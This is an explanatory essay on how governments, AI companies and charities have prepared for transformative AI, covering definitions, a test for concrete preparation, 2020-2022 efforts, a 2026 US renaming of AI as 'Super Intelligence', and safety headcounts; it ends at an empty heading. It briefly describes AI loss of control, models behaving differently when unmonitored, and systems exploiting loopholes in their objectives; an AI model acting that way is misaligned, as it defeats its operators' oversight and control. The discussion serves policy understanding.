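# Preparation for transformative AI beyond commercial development

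## What counts as preparation for transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Preparation for it means work done in advance to reduce the harm from such a change, such as testing new AI models for dangerous abilities, passing laws, planning for emergencies, or working out how people would live if machines did most paid work. Governments, charities and universities do some of this work, as do companies that build and sell AI, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies also have commercial reasons to make their systems behave well, so it can be difficult to tell how much of this work they do for those reasons.

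How much preparation exists depends heavily on what counts as preparation. A minister can describe a subsidy for data centres as preparing the country for AI, and a company can classify repairing a faulty chatbot as safety work. The total effort is large if such activities count, but may be fairly small without them.

### Transformative AI and AGI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short version and a detailed one. In the short version, transformative AI is any AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose this comparison because he wanted to know how large a technology's effects could be, and these were the largest changes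 in history he could think of. Both happened within about the last ten thousand years, and one within the last three hundred, so he thought it a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented.

The detailed version has three branches, and a system needs to fit only one of them:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
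- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of total wages, unaided and for roughly what it would cost to employ people.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to drive the transition itself.

Only the branch about jobs describes something an observer could check beforehand. The other two branches and the short version depend on how history turns out, and by the time historians agree that a revolution took place, it is too late to prepare for it. People planning for transformative AI therefore have to plan around abilities and warning signs, and accept that some of their plans will prove unnecessary.

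People often use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "transformative AI" interchangeably, but AGI is defined by what a machine can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world. Karnofsky quoted the definition of AGI then on Wikipedia, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. A looser definition requires only that AI match or exceed people at most cognitive work. Karnofsky expected that AGI would probably be transformative, but he thought AI could be transformative without being AGI. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did and still be useless at most other jobs. A big drop in the labour needed to make sense of surveillance data might also be transformative, depending on its consequences. A government that prepared only for AGI would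 have no plan for either case.

The definition is hard to apply precisely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four existing definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, since it is unclear what would count as a radical change to welfare, wealth or power. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and thought their confusion understandable. This vagueness is a serious problem for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. It matters less for judging preparation, because we can check whether a ministry has an emergency plan, and whether anyone has practised it, without settling how large a change must be to count as a revolution.

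### "Super intelligence" in US official usage

In AI research, "superintelligence" normally means something far beyond present systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Karnofsky also quoted, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". However, US executive branch documents have used nearly the same word for AI of any kind since 29 September 2026.

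On that day President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. The order's definitions section, included in the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same scope that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026). This definition would seem to include spam filters. The order also refers to the "transformative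 capabilities" of today's technologies, but it doesn't use "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense.

A week earlier, Trump had argued at the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The Hindustan Times attributed the change to public relations, at a time when 71% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails on AI. Agencies moved quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, has had a web page on AI since 2017. By the day after the order, NIST had retitled the page *Super intelligence* (2017), though its menu still lists the agency's AI Risk Management Framework.

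Readers unaware of this change in terminology can make two mistakes. The first is to assume that "super intelligence" in an official title means superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two examples. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is an interagency group that coordinates federal AI policy, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a page of voluntary promises by six technology companies. Neither title is evidence that anyone in Washington has a plan for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The second mistake is to search federal documents for "artificial intelligence", find nothing, and conclude that the government has stopped working on it. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered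 America.gov* (2026) warns companies about this mistake.

The meaning could still change. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to send him a proposed legal definition of super intelligence. But only Congress can amend the statute, as another law firm, Arnold & Porter, points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026), and the order places no obligations on private parties. Trump has talked as though it did, writing on 28 November that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, "will soon be making that term mandatory". The Russian state agency Sputnik reported the remark in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). If the commission does make it mandatory, the term may well spread to company filings too.

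### A test for concrete preparation

Public discussion of AI tends not to distinguish between building AI, making an AI product work well, and preparing for AI's severe or society-wide effects. Severe effects include AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot easily stop it. Society-wide effects include the disappearance of a large share of paid work.

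Government work on AI does not always count as preparation for transformative AI. America.gov, a portal launched by Trump, lets people ask questions about public services in plain language. It runs on two commercial AI models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The government is spending money and staff time on AI, but the result is a product. If officials correct the portal's wrong answers about Medicare, they improve that product. They would be preparing for transformative AI if they worked out how to keep public services running when a severe fault forced them to switch those models off everywhere at once.

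Good intentions are no better as a guide than the type of institution, since almost everyone who works on AI professes to want it to go well. A more useful approach is to ask four questions about any piece of work that someone offers as preparation:

1. Who is responsible for it?
2. What money or staff does it have?
3. What power does it have to act?
4. Has anyone carried out the action, or at least rehearsed it?

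The question about power is easy to overlook. An office can have a director and a generous budget and still be unable to obtain a model from an unwilling company, delay a release, or order anyone to disconnect a computer. Its staff can write to people who have those powers, which helps, but less than the budget would suggest. The question about rehearsal is there because plans tend to fail on details that nobody notices on paper. For example, two agencies may each assume that the other will make the call, or the only engineer who knows how to shut a system down may be on holiday.

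For companies, another question is whether they would do the work for profit anyway. Work they would do anyway may well be valuable, but it is part of ordinary business and would go ahead even if nobody had ever worried about transformative AI. This question is the hardest to answer because it concerns what a company would have done in different circumstances. Work is less likely to have been done for profit anyway if it delays a launch or loses sales, or if customers would not notice its absence. Even then, a company may be protecting its reputation or trying to head off regulation. The test is whether the work would have happened regardless, and a company's motives are only evidence about that.

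A national strategy may say that the government takes the long-term risks of advanced AI seriously, as Britain's did in 2021. On its own, such a statement does not count as preparation. It makes the government as a whole responsible, which in practice means no particular official is. It also provides no money, staff or powers, and describes no action that anyone could rehearse. An official trying to set up a testing team might still find the statement useful, because she can cite it when she asks the finance ministry for a budget, but preparation starts when she gets the budget.

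A company's work on making its chatbot follow instructions looks much stronger. It has a team with a manager, probably a large budget, full power to change the model, and a record of having changed it many times, so all four answers are good. The answer to the question about profit is weaker, because customers pay for a chatbot that does what they ask and leave if it doesn't. The case isn't clear-cut, since a model that reliably obeys its operators is also less likely to escape their control, and some of the same techniques may serve both purposes. The work that goes beyond what customers will pay for would count as additional, such as checking whether the model still obeys when it has reason to conclude that nobody is monitoring it, and holding back a profitable release if it doesn't.

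A publicly funded laboratory that tests AI models for dangerous abilities is a stronger example still. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US has a centre in the Commerce Department (CAISI, later CAISSI). Such a laboratory has a budget, technical staff and a head who answers to a minister, and if it has tested real models, it has gone beyond planning and carried out its main task. Its weakness is its limited power. Where companies hand over their models by agreement, they can also refuse, and where the laboratory can only report its findings, somebody else has to decide whether to act on a bad result. It is fair to call this concrete preparation for detecting a danger, but whether it is also preparation for stopping one depends on who reads the report and what they can do in response.

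The test sorts work by how ready it is for use, so excellent research can score poorly. It is therefore reasonable to object that the test is unfair to research and argument, which have no power to act and nothing to rehearse, even though the practical work depends on them. Karnofsky's essay itself would have scored poorly if it had not also announced that a grantmaking foundation was about to make AI risk a major priority. A pass also doesn't mean that enough of the work is being done, since five people with a small budget, limited powers and one successful drill would pass.

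### How soon it might be needed

Whether an effort is enough also depends on how much time is left. Informed people have disagreed widely about that, partly because they are forecasting different events.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the early end of the range. Its members forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, came only three months after their previous forecasts. In it, Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their dates had moved slightly earlier again.

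Older forecasts often concerned a broader event. Karnofsky discussed a survey, published by Müller and Bostrom in 2014, that asked researchers when AI could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For a 10% chance, the median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034; for a 90% chance, the answers still fell well within two hundred years. Karnofsky had major reservations about such surveys because he believed that most respondents answered without much thought and that people who engage with the question may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He also quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. All of these views are at least ten years old, and the people who held them may well have changed their minds.

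The two events could happen years apart. AI could replace programmers in 2028 and still be worse than a typical lawyer or architect for many years afterwards. Neither event is the same as transformative AI. The main disagreement is probably over how quickly the rest would follow once AI can write the software for its own successors, and nobody has data on that.

The dates matter because different kinds of preparation take different lengths of time. If the early forecasts are right, a law that needs two years to pass and another two to take effect will come too late for the first large shocks, and governments will have to rely on the staff and powers they already have. If transformative AI is still decades away, there is time to train researchers and build institutions, but an emergency drill held in 2026 will be long out of date by the time it is needed. Preparation can start before the timing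 is settled. In 2016 Karnofsky thought very high uncertainty was the only defensible position, but he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more and considered that sufficient reason to begin.

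## What governments, laboratories and charities had in place between 2020 and 2022

By the end of 2022, most of the funded work on transformative AI was research, and small teams at AI companies and charity-funded institutes did nearly all of it. Governments had published long plans for AI, but mainly to increase its development and use. The US and the UK both mentioned AGI in official texts, but neither had an office to test advanced models for dangerous abilities or a law for blocking the release of a model that had them.

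### The United States

Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed the bill over unrelated matters, but the House overrode him by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day 2021. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) described the AI provisions as the most substantial federal legislation on AI up to then. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2020), a Washington think tank, went further, arguing that Congress had shown it "collectively realizes that AI will be transformative".

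The law's wording supports a more modest reading. The United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists four purposes: to keep the US ahead in AI research, to lead the world in trustworthy AI, to prepare workers for AI throughout the economy, and to coordinate research across civilian, military and intelligence agencies. Congress meant to prepare workers mainly through education, and told agencies to support school and university courses, training programmes and fellowships. These would help people build AI or work alongside it, but would do much less for them if transformative AI eliminated their whole occupation.

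Congress authorised nearly $4.8 billion for AI work at the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, and about $1.15 billion at the Department of Energy, both for 2021 to 2025. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still vote the money each year. Some of it could have gone to safety, because the Energy Department's research topics included the safety, robustness and control of AI systems, and new AI research institutes could use their grants to build testbeds for evaluating systems before deployment. But Congress didn't reserve a share for either purpose or put any duties on AI companies.

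Congress created an advisory committee of outside experts to advise the president on thirteen subjects. One is the state of AI science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", which is the law's only mention of AGI. Another is workers displaced by technology. The committee's first report was due by 1 January 2022, but the Commerce Department didn't appoint the members until April 2022.

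Congress had also set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021). The *Final Report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) repeats their mandate, which was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security. That mandate gave them little reason to consider whether some AI development should be delayed.

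The commissioners delivered a plan for winning a competition with China. They wanted the government to spend billions more on AI and to be "AI-ready by 2025". Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* highlighted that goal and their proposals for defending the country against AI-related threats. They also wanted intelligence agencies to automate many of their tasks by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, which quoted Schmidt's summary: "more money, more talent, stronger leadership". In December 2021, during an online discussion that began with Gooen's *Why don't governments seem to mind* (2021), a reader looked for AGI in the report. He had hoped a section on "adversarial AI" would be relevant, but it was about something else. This is one person's impression of a document of several hundred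 pages, though it fits the commission's mandate.

### The United Kingdom

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and the unforeseeable changes it would bring for Britain and the world. The sentence comes near the end of a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and the next paragraph covers deepfakes, misinformation and attacks on infrastructure.

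The tasks ministers listed after that sentence deserve more credit than the sentence itself. The Office for AI, a small government unit, would coordinate how departments assessed long-term AI risks and check how much technical expertise the government had. Within six months, officials would set up "horizon scanning", or watching for developments that could matter later. Over a year or more, they would work with the security services, the military and leading researchers on preventing catastrophes. Ministers also promised to monitor AI progress more closely and said that central government would consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue".

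These tasks were mostly to gather information, which was sensible in 2021, when few officials knew much about the subject. However, ministers specified no funding for them and didn't say what would happen if the findings were alarming. The only enforceable power they cited was the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block or unwind company takeovers. They could have used it to stop a hostile buyer from acquiring an AI company, but not to stop a British-owned company from building something dangerous.

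### The European Union, China and international bodies

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act was the most forceful government text of the period. It would have let regulators fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, but the EU did not adopt the law until 2024.

The Commission sorted AI by what people would use it for. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to put strict requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Most other uses would face light rules or none. This works for a tool that does one job, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the Commission's text had no category for such models. A company could have released a very capable model without meeting any high-risk requirements, as long as it didn't offer the model for a high-risk use. If another firm then turned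 the model into a hiring tool, most duties would have fallen on that firm. National governments began adding provisions on general-purpose systems in November 2021, and a year later they agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to these systems. The Commission's text did not address loss of control over AI or changes on the scale of an industrial revolution.

In July 2017 China's State Council published a development plan that aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year. The plan also called for laws, ethical norms and a system for assessing AI safety. An expert committee under the science ministry issued the ethical norms in September 2021. They require that people be able to halt an AI system at any time and that AI always remain under human control. These requirements come closer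 to addressing loss of control than anything in the American law, but the committee attached no penalties to the norms and assigned nobody to check whether developers' systems could be halted.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, including one that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle. In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a much longer recommendation on the ethics of AI. Under the recommendation, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Neither text is binding or discusses AGI, though UNESCO's mentions that AI might in the long term challenge people's sense of their own agency. Funding for this diplomacy was modest. The UK Government cited £1 million for research on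 data trusts, which are arrangements for managing shared data, as an example of its support.

### AI companies

Several AI companies, unlike most governments, said openly that they were trying to build AGI. OpenAI was the most explicit about what should happen if somebody succeeded. Its Charter of April 2018 defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

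This is an unusual promise for a company to make, and it commits OpenAI to a specific action. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether the rival's chance of success is better than even, and it would make both judgements when it had the most to lose by giving up. The promise also covers only safety-conscious rivals, so OpenAI would be free to keep racing if a reckless company were in the lead, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

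OpenAI's capped-profit structure was a more practical measure. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and needed far more capital than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment, under the control of the nonprofit's board. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high would only matter if AI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich. The structure also moved OpenAI towards commerce, since the new company was meant to attract investors. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

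DeepMind, which Google had owned since 2014, had a team working on the safety of AGI. Its researchers studied, for example, how AI systems exploit loopholes in the objectives people give them, such as scoring points in a game without playing it as intended. They had salaries, computers and a record of published work, but there is no public evidence from those years that they could block a project. DeepMind's leaders also negotiated for years for more legal independence from Google, partly because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI, but the talks failed in 2021.

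In the same year, a group of former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the company Anthropic to concentrate on safety research. It raised $124 million in its first funding round. One participant in Gooen's discussion pointed out that it had few staff and nothing to sell at the time, and he saw the investment as a financial bet on incredible progress in AI. Gooen thought that most of the money came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Schmidt also invested, a few months after his commission had urged the US to win the AI competition.

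If Gooen was right about the investors, many of them probably cared about safety for its own sake. But Anthropic planned to study safety by building large models, which would take far more money than sympathetic donors could supply. Few people inside companies worked on safety. For Our Posterity's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from shortly after this period, put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people in a company of around 400.

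### Charities and research institutes

Outside the companies, most of the people who studied transformative AI worked at a handful of institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley had worked on the theory of controlling superhuman AI since the 2000s. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the University of California, Berkeley, had the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In Washington, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology advised officials, mostly on nearer-term questions such as computer chips and Chinese AI.

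Open Philanthropy was the main funder of this field. Most of its money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Wiblin and Karnofsky's *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021), Karnofsky, by then its co-chief executive, said that it gave "tens of millions of dollars" to longtermist causes, which donors choose for their effect on the distant future. AI was only one of these causes. He also said that Open Philanthropy had much more money available than it could find good uses for, and he doubted that its grants would double even if his staff found every suitable person.

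Having one dominant funder made the field fragile and less independent of the companies than it might appear. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million, which came up in Karnofsky's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, whom he thanked for comments on early drafts in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*. These ties do not mean that the institutes softened their criticism, but a researcher who wanted to argue that these companies should not exist had few other places to apply for money.

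In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, one of the few detailed plans for the economic side of transformative AI. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The proposal measures profits as a share of world economic output, and the rate of giving rises in steps, as with income tax.

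Suppose a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. World output in 2020 was roughly $85 trillion. A company with annual profits of $1.7 trillion, or 2% of that, would owe 1% of $765 billion plus 20% of $850 billion, which is about $178 billion, or around a tenth of its profits. The money would go towards benefiting humanity broadly, especially people harmed by the new technology.

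The clause is attractive because companies could sign it while such profits were still a remote possibility, when the promise would cost them almost nothing. But they might be tempted to break it later. A company that earned 2% of world output could afford a very long lawsuit, and might have more influence than the government whose courts were supposed to enforce the contract. It might also move its profits to a subsidiary that had never signed. No leading AI company had adopted the clause by the end of 2022, although OpenAI's profit cap rested on a similar idea.

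### Which efforts were concrete preparation

Eight efforts addressed transformative AI, or at least touched on AGI or loss of control. The Commission's proposal, the NSCAI report and the OECD and UNESCO principles were not about transformative AI, so there is little point in assessing them as preparation for it.

| Effort | Who was responsible? | What money or staff? | What power to act? | Carried out or rehearsed? |
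|---|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to track progress toward AGI | An advisory committee, from April 2022 | Support from a White House office | Advice only | No report by the end of 2022 |
| UK tasks on long-term AI risk | The Office for AI, for coordination | No separate budget | None over what companies build | Some assessment work, no drill |
| China's norm that people can halt AI | Developers in general | None | No penalties | No |
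| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | OpenAI's leaders | The company's own | Full power over its own work | No |
| OpenAI's profit cap | The nonprofit's board | The company's own | Contracts with investors | In force, but never reached |
| Safety teams at AI companies | Team leaders | Salaries and computers | Research and advice | Research, yes |
| Research institutes | Their directors | Charitable grants | Research and advice | Research, yes |
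| The Windfall Clause | Nobody, until a company signed | None | None | No |

Only the profit cap has a reasonable answer in every column, and it dealt with sharing out money, not with preventing harm. The safety teams and institutes do well on staff and completed work but fall short on power, since they could only report a danger. As for its promise to assist a rival, OpenAI had all the power it needed to stop its own work, but it had never practised doing so and hadn't published a procedure for deciding when to stop.

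The UK tasks were the best of the government efforts. They had an owner and, with a budget, could have grown into something larger. In 2022, though, a British official would have had to ask the company behind a new American model whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Karnofsky's claim that few people were paying attention

People who followed the subject at the time thought very little was happening. In September 2021, Karnofsky wrote in *How to make the best of the most important century?* on Cold Takes that humanity was "terribly short on people who are paying any attention" to the most important challenges ahead. He repeated the point in *Call to Vigilance* and judged that civilisation wasn't yet up to those challenges. By then he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and two in three by 2100.

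He gave no head count, so the claim is an impression, but he was well placed to form one because his job was to find people to fund, and he had more money than suitable applicants. But he had a narrow idea of what counted as paying attention. He was looking for people who expected changes far beyond a rise in unemployment, who thought AI with the wrong goals was at least a plausible danger, and who wanted the best outcome for the whole world, not just their own country or company. Economists who studied automation and lawyers who worked on biased algorithms would not have qualified, and there were many more of them than of the people he was looking for.

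Karnofsky thought that even $1 trillion, sent to the right place, would not have solved the problem, because nobody knew what to spend it on. He cited an informal survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Their estimates of the chance that AI with the wrong goals would drastically spoil the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. There was also no established field of AI forecasting, and no expert consensus like the one on climate change.

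Karnofsky also distinguished two attitudes that lead to opposite policies. People with a "caution" attitude worry about building powerful AI too fast and want countries to cooperate so that nobody has to rush, while those with a "competition" attitude care most about who gets there first. He took both seriously, but expected competition to get too much weight because beating a rival is exciting and often lucrative. The American documents support his expectation. The first purpose of the 2020 Act is to keep the US in the lead, and NSCAI's commissioners had centred their report on competition with China six months before he wrote.

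### Why governments seemed unconcerned

On 23 December 2021 Gooen asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why governments didn't seem to mind that companies were openly trying to build AGI. He would expect officials to react if a company announced that it was building a private nuclear arsenal, or software that could break into any computer on Earth, but he wrote that they treated AGI companies like any other exciting technology business. He added that he had written the post quickly and was no expert on government.

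Another participant, Peter Wildeford, asked what signs would show that the US government did mind. Gooen said he would expect politicians to talk about AGI in public, intelligence officers to attend AGI conferences and ask many questions, agencies to publish detailed scenarios and hire specialists, and early laws to mention AGI by name. Judged by that list, he was slightly too pessimistic. Congress had already named AGI in a law, and British ministers had named it in a national strategy three months earlier, although nobody in the discussion mentioned either. But most of the signs he listed were absent, as far as anyone outside government could tell.

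The most popular explanation for the inaction was disbelief in AGI. When Gooen's post reached Hacker News, a forum for programmers, most commenters thought AGI was a pipe dream. A data scientist in the original discussion said that nobody he had met outside effective altruism seriously expected computers to take over the world within decades, and pointed out that DeepMind had been worth only $400 million in 2014. If officials shared this view, their inaction was reasonable. Others replied that the warnings were well known, since Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had voiced them, and Bostrom's book on superintelligence had been a bestseller in 2014.

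Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, thought governments paid little attention to transformative AI mainly because it still seemed far off. In his view, they were about as interested in existing AI as in clean technology or satellites, but were bad at planning several decades ahead. He expected them to pay more attention as transformative AI came closer, as they had with nuclear and biological weapons. Greg Colbourn objected that a 10% chance of it within fifteen years already justified urgent action, and that people would not ignore the same odds of aliens arriving. David Manheim disagreed, expecting governments with reliable evidence that aliens would arrive in ten years to "respond by fighting about it and commissioning studies".

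Later events fit Belfield's explanation well: Britain founded its testing institute in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

Several people blamed the way governments work. One argued that politicians who want to achieve anything must first win the next election, and that voters regard superintelligence as a topic for casual conversation. Another noted that the average member of the House was 58 and the average senator 64, and that most came from politics, business or law. A third pointed out that many AI policy specialists saw talk of existential risk as a harmful distraction from present problems, so an official who raised it risked appearing to work against the public interest.

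Manheim pointed to the limits of agencies' legal powers. The Defense Department may not interfere publicly in domestic business, and the FBI can only enforce existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission can write new rules, and was already drafting some for particular uses of AI. He regarded such limits on agencies as part of what separates a liberal state from a dictatorship. If he was right, officials in several agencies could have been worried about AGI without being able to show it, and only Congress could have changed that.

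Governments also seemed to neglect ambitious technologies other than AGI. Jackson Wagner listed plans to colonise Mars, replace national currencies and generate cheap fusion power, as well as obvious steps against future pandemics that nobody was taking. Another participant thought governments were right to ignore most of these because the grander plans would probably fail, but agreed that neglecting pandemics was plain incompetence.

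The remaining explanations depended on governments being able to act late. Derek Shiller suspected that intelligence agencies were quietly tracking AI development, and that the government could nationalise a company or shut it down if transformative AI were six months away. Another participant thought officials were counting on being able to switch off the servers by force, but doubted that this would work against an advanced system. Gooen worried that one part of the government might conclude that there was a 5% chance of AGI within six months, and that the parts with the power to act would probably do nothing.

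## How many people work on AI safety and who pays for it

The equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers worked on AI safety in 2025, according to the most detailed public count, and the true number is probably higher. AI safety here means research, testing and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Companies pay their own safety staff. Charitable donors and, increasingly, governments fund most of the rest. Donors have promised far larger sums since 2025, but mostly for a mix of causes that includes AI safety.

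### Counting the people

Karnofsky had no head count in 2021. Stephen McAleese published one a year later and updated it in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. He estimated that the field had about 400 FTEs in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. For 2025, he estimated about 600 in technical research and 500 in the other group.

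He listed every organisation he knew of that worked on AI safety, then estimated how many people worked at each one from its team page, LinkedIn and its published research. If only some of the staff worked on safety, he guessed what share to count. He called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess".

Most of the 70 technical organisations on his list have ten people or fewer. The largest is Britain's AISI, with 50 technical staff and another 25 on governance. AISI, the European AI Office (50) and the US centre CAISI (10) together account for 135 people, about an eighth of the field. None of the three existed in 2022. The totals under his tables, 645 and 489, don't quite match the 600 and 500 in his text, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

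An organisation's estimated AI safety headcount can change severalfold depending on how much of its work one guesses is relevant. McAleese counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one of the centre's researchers said that it covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would reduce the count to about six. He expected the same problem with other broad institutes.

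Other errors make the count too low. A computer science professor may spend half her time making AI systems reliable without calling it AI safety, and her laboratory is unlikely to be on the list. The list also covers Chinese research thinly, and the only plainly Chinese entry among its technical groups is a team of ten at Peking University. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that present their work as AI safety. It puts the number at "a few thousand". This is a judgement without a published list behind it, but I wouldn't dismiss it as promotion.

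 80,000 Hours urges people to join the field because it is so small, so a higher number does nothing for its case.

Some of the apparent growth from 400 to 1,100 is probably people McAleese missed in his first estimate. Those totals imply growth of about 40% a year, but the trends he fitted to his newer data show about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff. Working back from 500 non-technical staff at 30% a year gives about 230 in 2022, but his earlier estimate was 100.

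To save effort, McAleese assumed in his newer figures for past years that each organisation had always been its present size. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. This method makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. He agreed with a reader who thought his figure of about 50 people for 2015 was too high. Another reader noticed that he had revised past figures upwards each time, and calculated that if this continued, the current count could be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese thought his change in method partly explained these revisions.

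### Safety staff inside AI companies

Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest to count because the companies don't publish the numbers. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) asked four companies for their figures. They declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. It identified 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

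Glass.ai used a broad definition that included people who keep AI tools secure or stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, as well as temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Some of this is work a company would do anyway to keep its customers. McAleese used a narrower definition and got 40 technical staff at Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, according to the full column, which Mint republished as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. That may be true, since an engineer who builds both a model and its safeguards is hard to classify. But outsiders can't check the companies'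 claims because none of them supplied a better figure.

Job advertisements give a rough idea of the companies' plans. LinkedIn reported that AI safety vacancies rose by 91% in a year, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), but the count includes jobs such as child-protection policy. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs also increased within a year, from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

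### Charitable money up to 2022

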